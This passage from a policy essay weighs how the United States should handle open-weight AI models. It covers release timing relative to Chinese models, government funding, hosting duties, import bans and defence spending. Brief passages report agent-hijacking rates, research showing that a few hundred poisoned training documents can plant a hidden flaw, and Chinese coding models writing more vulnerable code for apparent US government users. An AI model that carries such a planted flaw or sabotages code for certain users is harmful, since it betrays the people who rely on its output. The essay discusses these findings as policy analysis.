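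The companies also have to gain more from the trade than they give up. Sharing technical information about threats is probably lawful already, so a safe harbor for that alone may not persuade a company to give away a model that competes with its own products. Permission to delay training together would be worth more to them, but Congress would be accepting a greater risk of a cartel to get open models. The Banks-Schiff bill would grant that permission without requiring any releases, so if it passed in that form, the companies would have no reason to accept the trade.

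Hedlin would have the government pay for open models directly. It would promise a fixed sum to American developers whose open models met set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. The total budget would be in the tens of billions of dollars, far more than the Manhattan Institute's plan would cost taxpayers, but it could support new developers, some of which struggle to raise money for a product they give away. The safe-harbor trade would instead make the supply of open models depend on the same leading companies whose power open models are supposed to limit.

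### Safe to publish and good enough to compete

A scheduled model has to be strong enough to draw users away from Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the range of such models may be narrow.

For cyber capabilities, whether a model is suitable for open release depends largely on timing. Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months. If an American company publishes its model sooner than that, it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. If it waits 12 months, its model will be five to eight months behind the Chinese ones. The best time is soon after a comparable Chinese model appears, when publication adds little danger and the model is still attractive. A fixed schedule could easily miss that moment, so the timing should depend on which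 models are already available.

This approach would still let the combined danger of many releases grow. That may be tolerable for cyberattacks if defenders keep pace. Defenders can't keep pace in biology, so the limit there should be absolute, and a Chinese release above it shouldn't justify an American one. Filtering the training data might keep a model below such a limit while leaving it good at coding, which many businesses want.

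A model also doesn't have to be the most capable to win customers. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report from Congress for which Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, explained that they consider performance, cost, speed and flexibility when choosing models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and in August 60% of American requests on the routing service OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A cheap American model a few months behind could still compete for much of this business.

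It could also be safer for the people who use it. In a 2025 evaluation cited by the Manhattan Institute, CAISI found that attackers could hijack software agents built on DeepSeek's models 12 times as often as agents built on leading American ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested. This resistance protects a business whose agent reads a malicious email. But a model that resists hijacking can still be too dangerous to publish, because a criminal could retrain its weights and use it to harm others.

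### When the strongest open models come from abroad

An American rule that stops an American company from publishing a model can't stop a Chinese company from publishing an equivalent one. The rule is most useful when the American release would be the first of its kind in the world, and becomes less useful once a comparable foreign model appears. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China's. This is a strong argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against withholding a model that is well ahead of every foreign one.

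The government could also limit imports by banning American businesses from using Chinese models. Amodei is right that a ban would do little to prevent misuse, but it makes more sense as a protection against sabotage. Researchers at Anthropic and AISI have shown that 250 poisoned documents in the training data can be enough to plant a hidden flaw in a model. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government.

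There is no public evidence that the Chinese government has planted such a flaw, as the Manhattan Institute acknowledges, and Uren finds the congressional report vague about the specific dangers. A general ban would make many businesses pay much more to avoid a risk that some, such as DoorDash, already manage by treating everything a model produces as untrusted. A ban limited to sensitive government networks and critical infrastructure would prevent the worst sabotage at much lower cost.

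Hosting duties apply no matter where a model was trained, because many people use Chinese models through American companies. Suppose criminals use an open model for 20 serious attacks a year and run 12 of them through American hosts. If the hosts detect and block six of those, but two of the blocked attackers carry out their attacks through a foreign service instead, the duties prevent four of the 20 attacks.

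A host's duties should depend on what it does. A company that runs the model can watch for attacks, but doing so reduces the privacy that draws customers to open models. A download site can see only who downloads the model, but it can remove versions stripped of their safeguards. Tse and colleagues warn that restrictions on an original model often disappear when users upload altered versions, so the site would have to check those versions separately.

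An agreement with China could deal with the problem at its source. Hedlin argues that one would be easier to reach if both countries published frontier models, because each would then be giving up something similar. If the United States had no open frontier models, its proposal could look like an attempt to cripple a Chinese industry. He compares sharing methods for safer open models to how Americans shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

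Publication is also easier to verify than training, since anyone can see whether weights have appeared online. It is harder to check that a company ran honest tests first, or that a supposed leak was an accident. Z.ai's part in the November framework shows that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts worst-case testing in principle. China's national cybersecurity standards committee has also called for model providers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and security duties. But neither the framework nor the committee's guidance commits the Chinese government to stopping a release, and Chinese companies gain users around the world by publishing.

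Investment in defence works without China's cooperation. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that a biological attacker also needs expertise, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and has to get past the companies that screen orders for DNA. Better models may reduce the need for expertise but can't supply the materials. The article uses this to argue against regarding open models as a weapons threat, but it is a better argument for making DNA screening compulsory for every supplier.

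Defence takes time and money, and it will always leave some systems exposed. But a repaired water system is harder to attack with any model, whether American, Chinese or stolen. If the government expects a foreign model with Kestrel's abilities within four months, paying for repairs at the utilities slowest to make them may protect more people than keeping Kestrel closed for a year.
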